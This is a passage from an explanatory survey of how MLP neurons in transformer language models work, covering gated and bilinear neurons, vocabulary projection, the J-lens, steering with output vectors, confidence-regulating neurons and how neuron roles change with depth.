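| Proportional change | aligned with w_gate only, up to sign | adds or subtracts the gate's direction, depending on u | 23,942 (6.8%) |
| Orthogonal output | not aligned with either | writes a direction that it does not read | 192,377 (54.6%) |

For example, a conditional enrichment neuron might have a gate that tests whether the text is a recipe, while w_up and v both point towards "butter". In a recipe, the neuron would strengthen any existing evidence for "butter". If the stream pointed away from "butter", the neuron would push it further away.

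Chance cannot explain these alignments. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.5 is about 30 standard deviations from zero. In OLMo-7B, 45% of neurons pass that threshold for at least one of their two sets of input weights.

The mix changes with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of all neurons write to a direction they read, but the share rises to as much as 50% in layers 7 to 11 of 28. More than 80% of these neurons perform conditional enrichment. The relatively few in late layers more often perform proportional change or depletion. The median cosine between w_up and the output vector follows broadly the same trend in all twelve models, from positive in the early layers to negative at the end. Some models, including OLMo-7B, also have many conditional depletion neurons, mostly in their middle and later layers.

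These patterns differ from those in GPT-2, an older model with ordinary GELU neurons. In GPT-2, the neurons that weaken the direction they detect appear mostly in earlier layers.

"Strengthen" is an approximation, because the input and output directions are rarely identical. One neuron in layer 4 of OLMo-7B activates on "Ireland", and its weights also relate to "Irish" and "Dublin". Such a neuron may add related information instead of just repeating its input. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that conditional enrichment neurons gather facts about a concept in this way, and that depletion neurons later remove what is not needed for the next prediction. They did not test either idea by ablation. The 0.5 cutoff splits a continuous range of values, and many neurons in the "orthogonal output" class lean slightly towards enrichment.

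### Removing the gate's nonlinearity

Cosines describe neurons one at a time. It is much harder to work out from the weights what a whole SwiGLU block computes, because SiLU's effect on each neuron's gate reading depends on the input. A bilinear block, which Shazeer's paper also included, removes this obstacle by leaving out SiLU, so each neuron's activation is gu. The signs of the two readings then don't affect the strength of the activation, so two negative readings produce as strong an activation as two positive ones.

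To find how much a bilinear block writes along some direction o, such as the one that promotes a particular next word, add up the neurons' contributions:

Σ_j (o · v_j)(w_gate,j · x)(w_up,j · x) = xᵀQx

The matrix Q depends only on the weights and on o. Any such expression is unchanged if one replaces Q by the average of Q and its transpose, which is symmetric. A symmetric matrix has a set of orthogonal eigenvectors e_k with eigenvalues λ_k, and the output becomes

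Σ_k λ_k (e_k · x)²

Each eigenvector is a direction that the block reads. Input along that direction increases the output along o if the eigenvalue is positive and decreases it if the eigenvalue is negative. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few directions explain most of the result, even when thousands of neurons contribute. Because the projections onto these directions are squared, x and −x give the same output.

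A single neuron with orthogonal input weights of length 1 has two such directions, their sum and their difference:

gu = ½ [((g + u)/√2)² − ((g − u)/√2)²]

For g = 3 and u = 2, this gives ½(12.5 − 0.5) = 6, as it should.

*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) used eigenvectors to break bilinear blocks into features, and reported that adding noise during training or penalising large weights made the features easier to interpret. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues found that a few interpretable directions accounted for much of the computation in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. They also reported that bilinear blocks perform competitively, and proposed them as a replacement for current activation functions. This weight-based method needs no sample of text, so its results do not depend on which examples a researcher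 collects.

For existing models such as Llama, the method captures only part of the computation. SiLU can be split exactly into two terms, which turns the activation of a SwiGLU neuron into

h = ½gu + ½gu × tanh(g/2)

where tanh is a smooth function that runs from −1 to 1. The first term is bilinear and open to the same analysis. The second is small when the gate reading is near zero, but at g = 3 it is already 91% as large as the first, and it continues to approach the same size as the gate opens further.

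## What a neuron writes back

A neuron affects the rest of the model only by adding hv to the residual stream, where h is its activation and v is its output vector. Since v is the same for every input, two unrelated passages that produce the same activation get the same addition from that neuron.

A neuron's addition to the residual stream can affect the next token in two ways. It changes the token scores directly, because it stays in the stream until the final matrix converts the stream into those scores. It can also change what later attention heads and MLP blocks write, because they read the stream too. A neuron in the last MLP block can only affect the scores directly, while a neuron near the start of the model may act mostly through later layers.

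### Keys and values

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) compares the MLP block to a key-value memory, an older kind of network component that stores pairs of vectors, each a key and a value. The memory compares an input with every key and returns a mixture of the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match well. In an MLP block, the rows of W_in are the keys and the columns of W_out are the values, so each neuron is one key-value pair.

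The two formulas differ only in how they weight the values:

memory: Σ_i softmax(x · k)_i v_i

MLP block: Σ_i ReLU(x · k_i) v_i

Softmax makes all the weights positive and scales them to add up to 1, so a strong match with one key reduces the weight of every other value. In an MLP block, a strong match with one key doesn't reduce the other weights. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active on a typical input. The block's output is a sum over hundreds of stored items, rather than the single item that the word "memory" may suggest.

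Geva and colleagues conjectured that a key matches a pattern in the preceding text and that its value makes the tokens that tend to follow that pattern more likely. Human annotators found recognisable patterns in the texts that activated the keys. Testing the claim about values requires a way to translate a value into a list of tokens.

### Projecting an output vector onto the vocabulary

The model's final matrix, the unembedding W_U, has one row u_t for each token t in the vocabulary. Let x be the residual stream after the last layer and ρ its root mean square. With the learned scale of the final normalisation folded into W_U, token t receives the score u_t · x / ρ. Since x is the sum of everything that the blocks have added to the embedding, one neuron's direct contribution to the score is

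h (u_t · v) / ρ

Only the factor u_t · v differs between tokens. To project an output vector onto the vocabulary, one computes this dot product for every token and sorts the tokens by the result. This uses only the model's weights, so it can be done without running any text through the model.

Suppose the output vector of the "river bank" neuron has dot products of 0.4 with "water", 0.3 with "shore" and −0.2 with "loan". If the neuron's activation is 5 and ρ is 2, it raises the score of "water" by 1 and "shore" by 0.75, and lowers the score of "loan" by 0.5. The score of "water" therefore rises by 1.5 relative to "loan". Because the model turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, this multiplies the odds of "water" over "loan" by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

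The order of the tokens is the same for every positive activation, but a negative activation reverses it. The ReLU neurons in Geva and colleagues' model never have negative activations, but gated neurons can, so the bottom of their list can matter more than the top. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron promotes "John" in two questions that look unrelated, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

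Vocabulary projection captures only a neuron's direct effect on the output and misses its effects through later layers. It also assumes that a direction means the same thing in an early layer as at the end of the model, an assumption Geva and colleagues themselves called naive.

### How often values match what follows

Geva and colleagues used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with a vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens. For each of its 65,536 neurons, they found the passage in the training data that produced the highest activation. They then checked whether the next token in that passage was the top token in the neuron's vocabulary projection.

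In layers 1 to 10, the two tokens almost never matched. From layer 11 onwards, agreement rose quickly to 3.5%. A token picked at random would match in 0.0004% of cases, so the link between keys and values in the upper layers is far stronger than chance.

Still, 3.5% is a small share. The test is strict, since it compares one token with the continuation of one passage, and a value that favours "water" and "shore" fails if the passage happens to continue with "mud". Geva and colleagues also looked at the 100 values whose projections put the most probability on a single token. Of these, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and 46 matched the next token in at least one of their neuron's 50 strongest passages. Even among these 46, the match rates varied widely:

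| Layer | Top token of the value | Strongest 50 passages that continue with it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | part | 92% | "owing in large part" |
| 16 | line | 84% | "one ship of the line" |
| 15 | each | 68% | "resemble each" |
| 12 | jail | 4% | "twenty days in jail" |
| 13 | extratropical | 4% | "storms such as extratropical" |

The top two neurons complete set phrases, where the preceding words almost determine the next one. A rate of 4% means two passages out of 50, so neurons at that rate may promote the token as part of some broader effect.

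A layer's combined output often gives the highest score to a token that none of its neurons scores highest. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the score of "red", 2 to "blue" and 0 to "green", while another adds 0, 2 and 3 to the same tokens. The sums are 3, 4 and 3, so "blue" comes first. In Geva and colleagues' model, the top token of a layer's output differed from the top token of every neuron in that layer in at least 68% of examples, and this held for every layer they examined.

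### Concepts instead of single tokens

A value could have a clear meaning without predicting one particular token. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) tested this possibility in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They projected values from the same Wikipedia model and from GPT-2. For each value, annotators then looked for concepts shared by several of its 30 highest-ranked tokens. A concept could be semantic, such as a field of activity, or grammatical, such as a type of pronoun.

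In the Wikipedia model, the annotators assigned more than half of the top tokens to a concept, compared with over a third in GPT-2 and roughly a fifth for random vectors. People readily find a theme in any list of 30 words, so part of the apparent meaning in the real lists may come from the annotators.

The 2022 paper described prediction mainly as promotion, in which the winning token is the one the values push up most strongly. It also reported an early causal test, in which turning up a few neurons whose values favoured safe or polite words reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half.

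Both papers established vocabulary projection as a way to read output vectors, but they are now mostly of historical interest because their models are small by current standards and have ordinary rather than gated neurons. They also left the early layers unexplained. Geva, Schuster and colleagues suggested that these layers might not use the same space as the output vocabulary, so that projecting their output vectors gives meaningless lists. Early neurons might instead write readable features that aren't predictions of the next token. For example, the projection of a neuron that marks the text as a recipe might rank "recipe" highly, though the next word is usually something else.

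### The J-lens

In interpretability research, a lens is a method for turning a model's activations into something people can read. The result is usually a distribution over tokens (mischief, 2026, *the logit lens zoo*). The logit lens is vocabulary projection applied to the residual stream. A logit is a token's score.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which takes account of later layers. It is named after the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. *J-space, open models*, Elie's informal and largely AI-written account of experiments on open models, describes the measurement as nudging the residual stream at layer ℓ while the model reads some text and recording how the final layer's stream moves in response. Averaging over many positions and prompts gives a matrix J_ℓ, and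 multiplying by the unembedding turns the movement into changes in token scores.

The formula for the residual stream shows how the J-lens relates to vocabulary projection. The final stream is the stream at layer ℓ plus everything that later blocks add. A small nudge δ therefore arrives at the end unchanged, together with whatever change it causes in the later blocks' additions. If the matrix R_ℓ describes the average size of that second effect, then J_ℓ = I + R_ℓ, where I is the identity matrix, and the J-lens reading of an output vector v is

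W_U J_ℓ v = W_U v + W_U R_ℓ v

The first term is the ordinary vocabulary projection, and the second adds the average indirect effect. After the last layer, R_ℓ is zero, so the two methods give the same result.

A neuron's output vector might have a dot product of only 0.1 with the row for "Paris", but 0.5 with the input weights of a later ReLU neuron. If each unit of the later neuron's activation adds 2 to the score of "Paris", and that neuron is active in 30% of contexts, the average indirect effect is 0.3 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.3. The J-lens includes this indirect effect, so it gives "Paris" 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 instead of 0.1, which could be enough to move it from the middle of the list to the top.

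In any one context, however, the indirect effect in this example is either 1 or 0, never 0.3. An output vector that helps "Paris" in some contexts and hurts it equally in others would have an average effect of zero. The J-lens also measures the effect of small changes in activation, but a strong activation can push later neurons across their thresholds, and the effect is then no longer proportional to the activation.

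The directions found by the J-lens appear to play a role in the model's reasoning. In an experiment described in Mowshowitz's *No Space Like J-Space*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues replaced the concept "France" with "China" along these directions, and the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match. Several later computations must therefore have used the same representation, as one would expect if the stream works as a shared store.

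But the same experiments show limits to what the J-lens can reveal about neurons. At most a few dozen concepts are strongly present in this form at one time, and much of the model's processing doesn't depend on them. Removing all of them impaired internal reasoning and tasks such as translation, but the model stayed coherent and kept most of its abilities. A neuron can therefore be necessary even if the J-lens gives no clear reading of it.

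### Moving a neuron's output to another layer

An early neuron's output is much harder to read if every layer represents concepts in its own way. Shone and Dunlap cite four earlier works as evidence that representations change between layers. In one of them, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose and colleagues trained a separate translator for each layer. Each translator used a linear map plus a fixed shift to estimate the final residual stream from the stream at its layer. This tuned lens predicted the model's output better than the logit lens did, so the raw stream in the middle of a model is evidently not yet in a form suited to the unembedding.

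Such results have two possible explanations. The same concept may have one direction in layer 8 and another in layer 20, which would be a change of basis. Or each concept may keep its direction while the set of concepts in the stream changes. Suppose the stream contains "the Eiffel Tower" at layer 8 and later blocks add "Paris". A translator trained to predict the final stream will learn to map the "Eiffel Tower" direction to the "Paris" direction, even if each direction represents the same concept in every layer. Better predictions from a translator are therefore consistent with both explanations.

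Shone and Dunlap, whose work Anthropic published in November 2026, tested this more directly. They added neurons' outputs to the stream at other layers and used the J-lens to interpret the output vectors. If each layer had its own basis, a vector that meant "John" at its original layer should mean something else, or nothing, once moved. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and concluded that neurons write in an approximately fixed basis.

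A basis of this kind means that W_U J_ℓ v and W_U J_m v favour similar tokens for different layers ℓ and m, even if J_ℓ and J_m are not equal. Normalisation can also weaken the effect of the same output in a later layer, where the residual stream vector usually has a larger norm, without changing the output's meaning.

The architecture gives a reason to expect a concept's direction to be somewhat stable across layers. A neuron in layer 25 can read what both layer 5 and layer 20 have written, but it applies the same input weights to both, so it can most easily use their evidence for a concept if they write it in the same direction. Features that only the next layer or two will use don't need this stability, so a model could write them in any convenient direction and remove them soon afterwards.

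The result fits Belrose and colleagues' findings if most of the apparent drift is a change in content. It also makes it less likely that the near-zero agreement Geva, Schuster and colleagues found in the early layers was due to those layers using a wholly separate basis. However, their model was much older, and the words "roughly" and "most" leave room for exceptions. Agreement with the next token may have been the wrong test for neurons whose outputs mainly serve as inputs to later layers.

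### Output vectors as steering vectors

If an output vector has a stable meaning, adding it by hand should change a model's behaviour predictably. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to the residual stream to change behaviour, for instance to make answers more polite. They usually obtain it by training, or from activations on labelled examples that do and don't show the behaviour.

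*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The model adds v to the residual stream only in contexts that activate the neuron. To steer with a neuron, one adds a multiple of v regardless of context. This requires no training because v is already a column of W_out.

The hard part is choosing among hundreds of thousands of neurons. Shone and Dunlap selected them using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and J-lens readings of their output vectors. Either a Claude-based AI agent or a simple similarity search made the choice. In the open-weight models they tested, the selected neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods.

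They also tested the input side by using neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were therefore somewhat more competitive with trained alternatives in what they wrote than in what they detected, though the two tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

Successful steering shows that a neuron's vector can produce a behaviour, but not that the model normally uses that neuron to produce it. A vector for "French" might make a model answer in French even if the neuron that writes it is rarely active, since many neurons could write similar vectors. Researchers have to ablate a neuron to find out how much the model relies on it. The comparison also concerns neurons chosen for a purpose, so it provides little evidence about how useful a typical neuron would be.

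### Neurons that suppress tokens

The lowest-scoring tokens in a projection can form a clear pattern even when the highest-scoring ones look meaningless. If an ordinary neuron's output vector points away from "when" and a few related words, those words will have large negative dot products, while the top of the list will contain unrelated tokens that score slightly above zero. An annotator who sees only the 30 highest tokens may conclude that the neuron has no interpretable output.

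A gated neuron can both promote and suppress the same tokens, as the OLMo-7B neurons for "when" and "again" described earlier do. This complicates the 2022 view that feed-forward layers make predictions by promoting tokens. But for the final probabilities, the difference between promotion and suppression is partly a matter of description. Adding the same number to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so lowering one token's score by 2 has the same effect as raising all the others by 2.

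Suppression is useful when the residual stream contains evidence that should not determine the next word. A model processing a text about rivers may represent "river" strongly at many positions, but it should seldom predict "river" as the next word.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons hardly favour any token over another. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies one such type, called entropy neurons. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. These neurons have unusually long output vectors, but almost entirely in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so their vocabulary projections are nearly flat.

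They act through the final normalisation. Let n be a vector whose dot product with every u_t is approximately zero. Adding n to the final stream x changes the score of token t from

u_t · x / ρ to u_t · (x + n) / ρ′ ≈ u_t · x / ρ′

where ρ′ is the new root mean square. If n is orthogonal to x, ρ′ is larger than ρ, and every score shrinks by the same factor. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the differences between them become smaller.

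Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which give them probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. Adding an orthogonal vector as long as the stream multiplies ρ by √2, so the scores become 2.83, 1.41 and 0, and the probabilities become 77%, 19% and 5%. The neuron has spread the probability more evenly without changing which token is most likely. A short vector would barely alter ρ, which explains why entropy neurons need long ones.

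Stolfo, Wu and colleagues tested this mechanism by comparing a neuron's effect on the output with and without the change in normalisation. When the researchers held the normalisation fixed, most of the effect of entropy neurons disappeared. They found entropy neurons in several families of models with up to 7 billion parameters. In one case study, the neurons adjusted the model's confidence when it was continuing a passage that had appeared earlier in the text. Copying the earlier passage is usually right, but a confident mistake produces a large loss.

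The J-lens as defined above would also miss this effect, because for a neuron in the last layer it gives the same result as the vocabulary projection, which leaves out the final change of scale.

The other type, token frequency neurons, shifts the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of words. Each one changes a token's score roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. A word that makes up 5% of all text is 50,000 times as common as one that occurs once in a million words. If the factor is 0.1, the neuron triples the common word's odds relative to the rare one, since 50,000^0.1 is about 3. Moving towards the overall frequencies is a sensible fallback when a model has little evidence about the next word. The top tokens in such a neuron's projection may be common words with no shared subject, which an annotator could easily dismiss as noise.

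## What neurons respond to at different depths

If later neurons build on what earlier ones write, neurons near the start should respond to words and short phrases, and later neurons to properties that take more steps to work out. Several studies from 2020 to 2024 found roughly this pattern, but they are now of historical interest because their models are old and have no gated neurons. A 2026 study that includes gated models found a less regular trend.

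### From last words to topics

Geva and colleagues examined the inputs as well as the outputs of their 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 in all, and ran the model on every sentence in the training data. They recorded each neuron's activation after the first word, the first two words and so on, then kept the 25 prefixes that activated it most.

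Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of a neuron's 25 prefixes. They called a pattern shallow if it was a recurring word or phrase, and semantic if it was a recurring topic. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes matched at least one pattern.

Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, where the prefixes that activated a neuron often ended in the same word. Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16. One neuron in layer 1 responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 6 responded to military texts ending in "base" or "bases". A neuron in layer 16 responded to text about television shows, though the passages had no obvious wording in common.

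Prefixes that shared a pattern could differ in meaning. Most of the 25 prefixes for one neuron in layer 5 ended in "press", but the word meant reporters in some, pushing a button in others and a wrestling move in one. Two of the remaining prefixes ended in "switched", but a pattern had to appear in at least three prefixes to count.

In a second experiment, which didn't rely on human judgement, Geva and colleagues took 100 neurons per layer and deleted the first token, the last token or a random one from each neuron's 50 strongest prefixes. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first, but its effect was smaller in the upper layers. Neurons there evidently depend less on the last token. That doesn't necessarily mean they detect something more abstract, because a neuron that adds up evidence from twenty ordinary words would also lose little activation if one of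 them were deleted.

### Phrases early, contexts in the middle

Sparse probing starts from a feature and searches for the neurons that predict it, whereas Geva and colleagues started from neurons and looked for what activated them. A sparse probe is a linear probe that uses at most k neurons. With k = 1, it finds the single best neuron for the feature, and larger values of k show how much other neurons add. Gurnee and colleagues probed Pythia models for more than 100 features in ten categories, including languages, parts of speech and facts about people.

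The neurons for two-word expressions mentioned earlier also responded to unrelated phrases, but in the early layers several of them together could identify an expression. Three neurons in one layer all responded to "social security", but their other phrases differed, so only "social security" activated all three strongly. The sum of their activations separated it almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. This method works well for two-word phrases because only one can end at any given token, so two phrases never activate the same neurons at the same position.

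The middle layers contained neurons that seemed to respond only to a single context, such as French text, US patents or code in one programming language. One neuron in the one-billion-parameter model activated on the word "return" in Go code but not in other languages that use the same word. To find such neurons, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over whole passages, then checked individual tokens to make sure a "French" neuron was not just responding to French nouns.

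They also ablated these neurons. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and left the loss on other text almost unchanged. In the largest, which has about 524,000 neurons, removing one raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. The French neuron also responded to French names in other languages, and Gurnee and colleagues stressed that they could not rule out other, very rare triggers.

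Larger models needed fewer neurons to identify programming languages and facts about people, but about as many for parts of speech and two-word expressions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that scale has two opposing effects. A larger model can dedicate neurons to rarer features, but it can also divide a broad feature among several neurons. Where a small model has one neuron for words in capitals, a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and emphasis in online posts. The broad feature is then harder to predict from a single neuron, although the model represents it in more detail.

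A feature that takes several neurons to predict may be in superposition, or it may consist of narrower features. For example, a layer might represent "athlete" through one neuron for each sport. Researchers can recognise this case because only one of the neurons is active for each athlete. A combination such as "living female footballer" is harder to recognise, since the neurons for "living", "female" and "football" would all be active together, as they would be if the feature were in superposition. Sparse probes also examine one layer at a time, so they cannot detect a feature that the model assembles over several layers.

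### Detectors for tokens and positions

Some neurons activate on a few particular tokens and almost nothing else. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for them in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so each neuron is either active or outputs exactly zero. Voita et al. counted a neuron as a token detector if it responded to at most five tokens, was active on at least 95% of those tokens' occurrences, and had at least 95% of its activations on those tokens.

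The largest model had 5,351 token detectors. Most covered variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Detectors for two- and three-token sequences followed similar trends. Larger models had more detectors of every kind, but even in the largest model they were a small fraction of the neurons.

The first half of each model also contained many dead neurons, which never activated in a sample of more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons were dead. The second half of each model had almost no dead neurons. Voita and colleagues suggest that the number of common words and phrases is limited, so the early layers can dedicate neurons to them and have some left over. Later layers handle far more concepts than they have neurons. The dead neurons might also detect patterns too rare to occur in the sample.

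The 350-million-parameter model was an exception, with no dead neurons and no comparable specialisation. It applies normalisation after each block, whereas the other OPT models apply it before. How neurons specialise in the early layers evidently depends on the architecture as well as the structure of language.

Other neurons responded to a token's position regardless of the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons were active over different sets of positions, and all ten were needed to cover the whole 2,048-token input. Position neurons in larger models were less precise.

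No layer of the 66-billion-parameter model had detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but all the layers together covered more than 10,000. Each new layer mostly covered tokens that the earlier layers had not, which fits poorly with the idea that each layer builds on the last. Voita and colleagues compare this to an ensemble, in which the layers divide up the vocabulary instead of refining each other's output. For example, one neuron in layer 1 detected "title" and another in layer 10 detected "school", but detecting "school" need not be any more complex than detecting "title".

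### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

The arrangement of neurons by depth could be an accident of one training run. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. They ran all five on 100 million tokens and correlated each neuron's activations in one model with those of every neuron in the others.

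With so many neurons to choose from, some high correlations would occur by chance. To correct for this, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer in the other models, which removes any special role of the neuron axes. A neuron's excess correlation is the average, over the other four models, of

(best correlation with a neuron) − (best correlation with a random mixture)

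They called a neuron universal if this value exceeded 0.5. In a 24-layer model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in a smaller GPT-2.

Depth was much more consistent than these percentages suggest. Across all neurons, not just the universal ones, a neuron's closest match in another model tended to be at a similar depth. To classify the universal neurons, Gurnee and colleagues used several hundred automated tests. Each test labelled every token by some property, such as whether it contained a digit or was a plural noun, and measured how much of the variance in a neuron's activation the label explained. The main families in the 24-layer model were at these depths:

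| Family | What activates the neuron | Where it is most common (layers numbered from 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token | a particular word or part of a word | layers 0 and 1 |
| Position | the token's place in the text | layers 0 to 2 |
| Previous-token | a property of the token before, such as containing a comma | layers 4 to 6 |
| Syntax | negation, plurals, verb forms | no particular depth |

The study also found many neurons that respond to topics and contexts, including medical text and places in Canada or Japan. Automated labels capture these neurons less well, so the study probably missed many others.

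The first three families fit a progression from words to context, but the syntax neurons do not. Universal neurons are also probably not typical. They are usually inactive and occasionally activate very strongly, as one would expect of neurons with a single clear meaning. The other 95% or more of neurons could be arranged differently.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons through the training of five models. They appeared early and became steadily more numerous, especially in deeper layers, and more than 80% remained universal at later stages. Ablating them significantly increased the loss, and those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the output. This may mean that later layers depend on these neurons, but a change in the first layer can disturb every later layer, whatever the neurons there do.

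### Word form and word meaning

The "press" neuron in Geva and colleagues' model responded to several unrelated meanings, but it could equally well be detecting a single word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, distinguished between these possibilities in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They used 407 nouns and verbs with clearly distinct senses, from texts in which people had labelled the sense of each word.

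They compared the MLP activations for four kinds of sentence pair: same word and same sense, same word but different senses, different words with the same sense, and different words with different senses. Suppose a shared word adds f to the similarity of the activations and a shared meaning adds m. If the two effects simply add up, as they nearly did in these models, the four similarities are c + f + m, c + f, c + m and c. Ait Hou and Hwa's measure is then

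R = ((c + f) − (c + m)) / ((c + f + m) − c) = (f − m) / (f + m)

R is 1 if only the word matters, 0 if word and meaning matter equally, and −1 if only the meaning matters. The table gives R for GPT-2, BERT (an older model that reads text in both directions), and LLaMA-2-13B (a gated model).

| Depth | GPT-2 (12 layers) | BERT (12 layers) | LLaMA-2-13B (40 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
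| About a quarter of the way | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| About halfway | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| About three quarters | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Last layer | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

In GPT-2, a shared word mattered about 6.5 times as much as a shared meaning in the first layer and 1.8 times as much in the last. Word form therefore lost influence relative to meaning in deeper layers, but it still mattered more than meaning in every layer of all the models tested. In LLaMA-2-13B, most of the decline came in the first quarter of the model, after which word form's relative influence rose and then fell again.

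These values probably understate how well GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 distinguish meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa measured activations at the ambiguous word, and these models process text only from left to right. In "the bank of the river", the activations at "bank" can't reflect "river", the word that settles its meaning. BERT uses context from both sides, which may be one reason why its R fell lower than GPT-2's.

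Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for individual neurons whose average activations for two senses of a word differed by more than two standard deviations. In GPT-2, 0.88% of neurons in the first layer met this standard for a typical word, and 0.72% in the last. Many small shifts across the layer seem a more likely cause of the decline in R, since the number of specialised meaning neurons doesn't grow.

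Some of these neurons may have passed the threshold by chance, since a few words had only five sentences per sense. With so few examples, normally distributed noise alone would push about 1.3% of neurons past the threshold, compared with about 0.03% with ten examples. But the group as a whole seems to matter. GPT-2 picked the right sense in 73% of new sentences. Ablating the sense-selective neurons lowered its accuracy by 8 percentage points, while ablating neurons that responded to both senses alike lowered it by less than 1 point.

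In GPT-2, 67% of the neurons that most reliably detected a particular word made little or no distinction between its senses. A neuron that responds to both "river bank" and "savings bank" may therefore look polysemantic when it is only detecting the word "bank".

### Other explanations for the trend

Layers compose only if neurons in later layers use the output of earlier neurons. We would expect composition to produce a trend from words to topics, but attention could produce one too. Suppose a neuron in layer 16 detects text about television. Attention heads could copy information about "episode", "season" and "NBC" directly from the embeddings of those words to the current position, where the neuron would add it up. The neuron would respond to a topic, and would still respond if the last token were deleted, even though it performed only a single linear test on individual words.

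GPT-2's first layer provides some evidence for this explanation. Only an attention block comes before its MLP neurons, but the share of them that are sense-selective, 0.88%, is as high as in any later layer. If even part of that share is genuine, attention and one linear test are enough to separate some meanings.

In the Pythia models, the attention and MLP blocks within each layer run in parallel, so the first MLP block receives information about only the current token and none of its neurons can detect a phrase. MLP blocks from the second layer onwards can receive context, but it arrives together with the output of the first MLP block. To separate the two influences, researchers have to remove the outputs of particular earlier neurons, hold the attention weights fixed and check whether a later neuron still activates. The ablations described above measured the model's predictions rather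 than the activations of later neurons.

Reliance on human judgement is another weakness. Geva and colleagues had only one person examine each neuron, and they assumed that three matching prefixes out of 25 would be unlikely by chance. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested how readily people find patterns by showing annotators sets of ten sentences, some chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the random sets, and they disagreed about another 38%. The most generous annotator reported 1.6 patterns per set and the strictest 0.56.

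Token deletion, automated labels and texts already labelled for word sense all reduce this problem. Their results support the trend better in early layers than in late ones. Many early neurons clearly detect single tokens and positions. But syntax neurons occur at all depths, and sense-selective neurons are no more common near the end of GPT-2 than at the start. A topic is also not necessarily more complex than a grammatical relation, even if people would call it more abstract.

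A neuron's strongest examples can also mislead, because they show only the extreme of its range. Geva and colleagues' annotators saw each neuron's top 25 prefixes from training data of over 100 million tokens, or about one prefix in four million. At least a tenth of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input, so the average neuron was active on around ten million prefixes or more.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a coordinate's apparent meaning could change completely with the source of the text. For one coordinate of BERT's final layer, the sentences from a question-and-answer site that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking out objects. Across four collections of text, each coordinate they examined had 2.5 different patterns on average. They attributed this partly to the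 narrow range of sentences in each collection and partly to BERT's tendency to place similar sentences close together. As a result, the sentences that activate almost any direction most strongly may resemble each other.

These coordinates belonged to a vector that summarises the sentence, not to MLP neurons. Random directions in that vector looked as meaningful as the coordinates, with patterns in 82% and 80% of cases respectively. This is weak evidence about MLP neurons, which have a privileged basis. But the choice of text can also affect what MLP neurons appear to respond to. One early neuron in the smallest Pythia model responded to many different phrases, including "prime factors". When Gurnee and colleagues searched ten billion tokens for its strongest examples, 16 of the top 20 were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". From those examples alone, the neuron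 would have looked highly specialised.

Researchers can guard against this by using several collections of text and checking activations across their full range. Voita and colleagues' 95% rule and the variance tests on the GPT-2 models both cover the full range. Such checks are easy for tokens and positions, because a program can label every case, but much harder for topics. The evidence is therefore weakest for the later neurons that are most relevant to composition.

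## Computing more features than there are neurons

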